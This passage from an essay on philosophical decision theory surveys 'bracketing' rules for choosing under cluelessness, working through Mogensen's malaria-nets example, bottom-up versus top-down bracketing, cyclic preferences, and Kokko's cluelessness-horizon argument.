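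Their main example comes from Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). A donor can buy malaria nets that save a child's life, worth 10, or pay Make-A-Wish to grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations get 50 if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor pays for the wish. If she buys nets, it could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, because nobody knows how the nets will affect population and growth.

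| | Child saved by a net | Child granted a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

(In the paper, the lower limit for the nets is 30 percent instead of 20. With that figure, buying nets is never better for future generations and is usually worse, so the acts are comparable for them and bracketing gives no overall verdict. The lower limit has to be below 30 percent for the example to work as intended.)

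If the donor goes by the totals, she may give to either charity. If she brackets, she sets future generations aside, compares 10 with 1, and buys the nets.

Better evidence could make her count the effects on future generations, since she isn't assuming that they cancel. Suppose she learned that buying nets would raise the chance of running out of resources to somewhere between 50 and 80 percent. Future generations would then get between −70 and −25 if she bought nets, and 5 if she paid for the wish. The wish would be better for them under every distribution and better in total, so she should pay for it.

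### One person at a time, or in groups

The rule has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside everyone for whom the acts are incomparable, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for groups for which the acts are comparable and that she can't enlarge without losing the comparison. She prefers an act if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If an act is better for some groups and worse for others, she has no preference.

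Both versions recommend the nets, but they conflict in other cases. Suppose an agent must choose between two acts that affect Ann, Ben and Cara. The results depend on a fact that the agent has no evidence about, so her probability for it ranges from 0 to 1.

| | If the fact holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| Second act | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

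The first act is better for Ann. It is better for Ben if the fact is more than two-thirds likely, and better for Cara if the fact is less than one-third likely, so the acts are incomparable for Ben and for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets Ben and Cara aside and recommends the first act because it is better for Ann. But the first act produces a total of 11 whether or not the fact holds, and the second produces 20. The acts are therefore comparable for all three people taken together, and top-down bracketing recommends the second. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

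*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a prize-winning essay in the EA Forum competition, defends the other choice. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann would object to the second act. Given what the agent knows, neither Ben nor Cara has grounds to object to either act, so the agent should do what Ann would ask. The top-down rule gives Ben and Cara a say as a pair, although neither has a view individually.

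The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Imagine infinitely many people, with exactly one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looks only at the list of levels will miss the improvement. The case shows that it can matter who gets what. Impartial Partially concedes that this doesn't establish bottom-up bracketing. The case also gives little help with Ann, because everybody in it is definitely better off.

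Even so, the arithmetic supports the top-down rule. Whatever the probability of the fact, the second act's advantages to Ben and Cara add up to 10. If the fact is 90 percent likely, for example, the second act gives Ben an expected loss of 7 and Cara an expected gain of 17. The agent doesn't know how the 10 is split between them, but that is a poor reason to let Ann's 1 outweigh it.

Impartial Partially is more persuasive in its reply to DiGiovanni, who has doubted whether bracketing carries much moral weight because the agent still cares about the effects she sets aside. It gives the example of an act that saves a life and also has an even chance of doing enormous good or equally enormous harm. Expected utility theory recommends saving the life, although the agent cares about the enormous harm too. So caring about an effect doesn't always give her a reason to choose one act over another.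 But in this example her estimate of the larger effect is zero, whereas she has no estimate of the effects she brackets.

If the agent has a single probability distribution, all acts are comparable for everyone, and both versions of bracketing give the same answers as expected utility maximisation. With a set of distributions, bottom-up bracketing can recommend an act that has lower expected utility under all of them, as it does for Ann. Top-down bracketing never does this in a single choice. It follows expected utility wherever the distributions agree and adds preferences where they don't, so it extends expected utility theory but is not expected utility maximisation.

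### Preferences that go in a circle

Both versions can produce circular preferences. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people and three plans, again with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1:

| | If the fact holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| Plan 2 | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
| Plan 3 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

Plan 1 beats plan 2 because it is better for the first person, the only person for whom the agent can compare them. Plan 2 beats plan 3 for the same reason. But plan 3 beats plan 1 because it is better for the second person by at least 8 and worse for the first by only 2. The rankings form a circle because the agent leaves the second person out of the first two comparisons but not the third.

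A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds plan 1, and the trader offers to swap it for a slightly worse version and then stop trading. She knows that if she refuses, he will offer plan 2, and if she refuses that, plan 3. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take plan 3 at the last offer, so she would take plan 2 at the offer before it. This makes her first choice one between plan 2 and the worse version of plan 1. She prefers the worse version of plan 1 and accepts it, although she could have kept the original by refusing every offer.

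Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying the rules in order. The agent first rules out any course of action that is worse in total than another available one under every distribution. This excludes both versions of plan 1, because plan 3 is better. She then uses bracketing to choose between plans 2 and 3, and takes plan 2. The drawback is that she chooses plan 2 over the worse version of plan 1, although she would choose that version if those two were her only options.

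They suspect that this solution handles information badly. An agent may be able to learn something that would let her compare effects she now sets aside, and their rule may not require her to learn it. This is a serious problem for anyone who also wants to keep options open, since learning more is the main reason to wait.

### People, places and times

The results also depend on what counts as a beneficiary. One commenter on the bottom-up essay imagines an act that gives him a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years, and has large long-term effects that he can't assess. If he divides the world into people, the injured person might also benefit from the long-term effects, so the act is incomparable for her. He therefore sets her aside and eats the snack. If he instead divides it into short periods of time, and the unknown effects come after the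 injury, the injury counts against the act and outweighs the snack.

Impartial Partially answers that the agent should count the injury if it makes the person's life worse overall, and that if he can't tell whether it does, that person has no grounds to ask him to remove the glass. Other moral rules would forbid leaving it there anyway. Buhler pointed out that the snack-eater can't be sure the snack improves his own life overall either, so he should set himself aside too, and then the rule gives no recommendation.

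Dividing by people causes more trouble when an act affects who will exist. Clifton, commenting as one of the judges, imagines Alice, who will have a happy life if the agent does A and will never exist if the agent does B. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, A is better for Alice. But vast numbers of other possible people would exist only under B, and the agent can't say which group matters more. Bracketing then gives the agent no more guidance than before.

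Impartial Partially calls the figure of zero made up, and quotes Mogensen, who finds it incredible that people who never exist have a level of welfare. If they have none, the agent could apparently set Alice aside. The essay argues that this can't be right, because if Alice would suffer terribly under A, that is surely a reason against it. It holds that Alice, if she came to exist, could object to A even if she has no level of welfare in the world where she doesn't exist. If A would also save Mel from malaria, and nobody knows how likely Alice's suffering is, the essay accepts that the agent may choose either act. It holds that a theory should give no verdict where the reasons really are unclear. DiGiovanni agreed that a lack of guidance doesn't show that bracketing is false, but pointed out that the essay had promised guidance.

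Another judge questioned how the essay picks out individuals. In the example with Ann, we can call whoever would receive 20 under the second act Twiggy. Twiggy is Cara if the fact holds and Ben if it doesn't, and either way Twiggy receives nothing under the first act. So the first act is certain to be worse for Twiggy. If we also name whoever would receive 10 under the first act, bottom-up bracketing no longer sets anyone aside, and it recommends the second act.

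A defender can reply that Ben and Cara are people and Twiggy is only a description. This is fair when the agent can identify Ben and Cara independently of what she does. It is weaker for people who don't exist yet, because we can refer to them only by descriptions such as "the first child born in Lagos in 2126", and which child fits the description will depend on what the agent does. Michael St Jules, a commenter, suggested matching people across possible futures by the shared causes of their psychology, such as common ancestry. The essay's author thinks matching people this way doesn't fit a view that starts from individual people.

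Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, since a region exists no matter who lives in it. This would make far more acts comparable. But Clifton acknowledges, in a passage the essay quotes, that such regions don't seem to matter morally in themselves. An agent may therefore have to choose between a division that makes moral sense and one that lets her decide what to do.

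### Kokko's horizon

In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, Kokko (2026) argues informally for a similar rule. A choice is meaningful only if the agent makes it for reasons she can know. Consequences about which she is clueless can't supply such reasons, so when choosing she should treat them like events she can't affect. She should therefore choose by the consequences she isn't clueless about, which are those within what Kokko calls the cluelessness horizon. This needn't make her less impartial, because she ignores the other consequences only for lack of knowledge.

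Kokko's argument follows Nicholas Maxwell's answer to the problem of induction, which is how to justify our belief that the future will resemble the past. We can learn about the world only if it has some order. If it has none, no method will work, so we lose nothing by assuming that there is order. Kokko argues that, similarly, an agent has to choose something and can be guided only by what she knows.

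The comparison is good up to a point. Someone who trusts induction in a world without order does no worse than anyone else could expect to do. Someone who ignores unknown consequences may cause a disaster that another choice would have prevented, but she can't identify that choice in advance. The argument therefore shows that she can't use those consequences. DiGiovanni denies that the known consequences give her a reason to act on balance, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

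DiGiovanni had already objected to Clifton's earlier version of the idea, on the grounds that one can divide up the effects in many ways. A donor could say that she knows the nets save lives and is clueless about the rest. She could equally say that she knows the nets make one flourishing future less likely, by raising the risk of extinction, and is clueless about everything else. Kokko replies that the second claim fails a simple test, because nobody can give a meaningful probability for that future or for how much the nets affect it.

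A commenter answered with a case in which both sides pass the test. Suppose a campaign against meat is good in expectation for farmed animals. It may be bad for wild animals, for instance if abandoned farmland fills with animals whose lives contain more suffering than pleasure. The agent can judge the effect on each group but not on both together. She should support the campaign if she draws the horizon around the farmed animals and oppose it if she draws it around the wild animals. Kokko's argument doesn't determine which horizon to use. Top-down bracketing, applied to the same two groups, gives no verdict.

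The same commenter denied that an agent must accept the argument just because she has to choose. The agent could act on honesty, loyalty or some other value instead. She might still decide to help the people whose interests she can compare, but she would then be helping some of those she affects without knowing whether she does good overall. The commenter thought this needed its own justification.

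Kokko also recommends trying to push the horizon back, and suggests that slowing down dangerous developments may be a good bet because it gives us more time to learn. Kokko isn't sure, since cluelessness might undermine that bet too.

An agent who follows the argument maximises expected value over the consequences she can foresee. Kokko states explicitly that such an agent has given up trying to maximise it over all consequences. In the running example, she would choose A because of its lead of 3.6, without claiming that x − y is zero. An expected utility maximiser may also choose A, but only if she has some reason to think that x − y is above −36.
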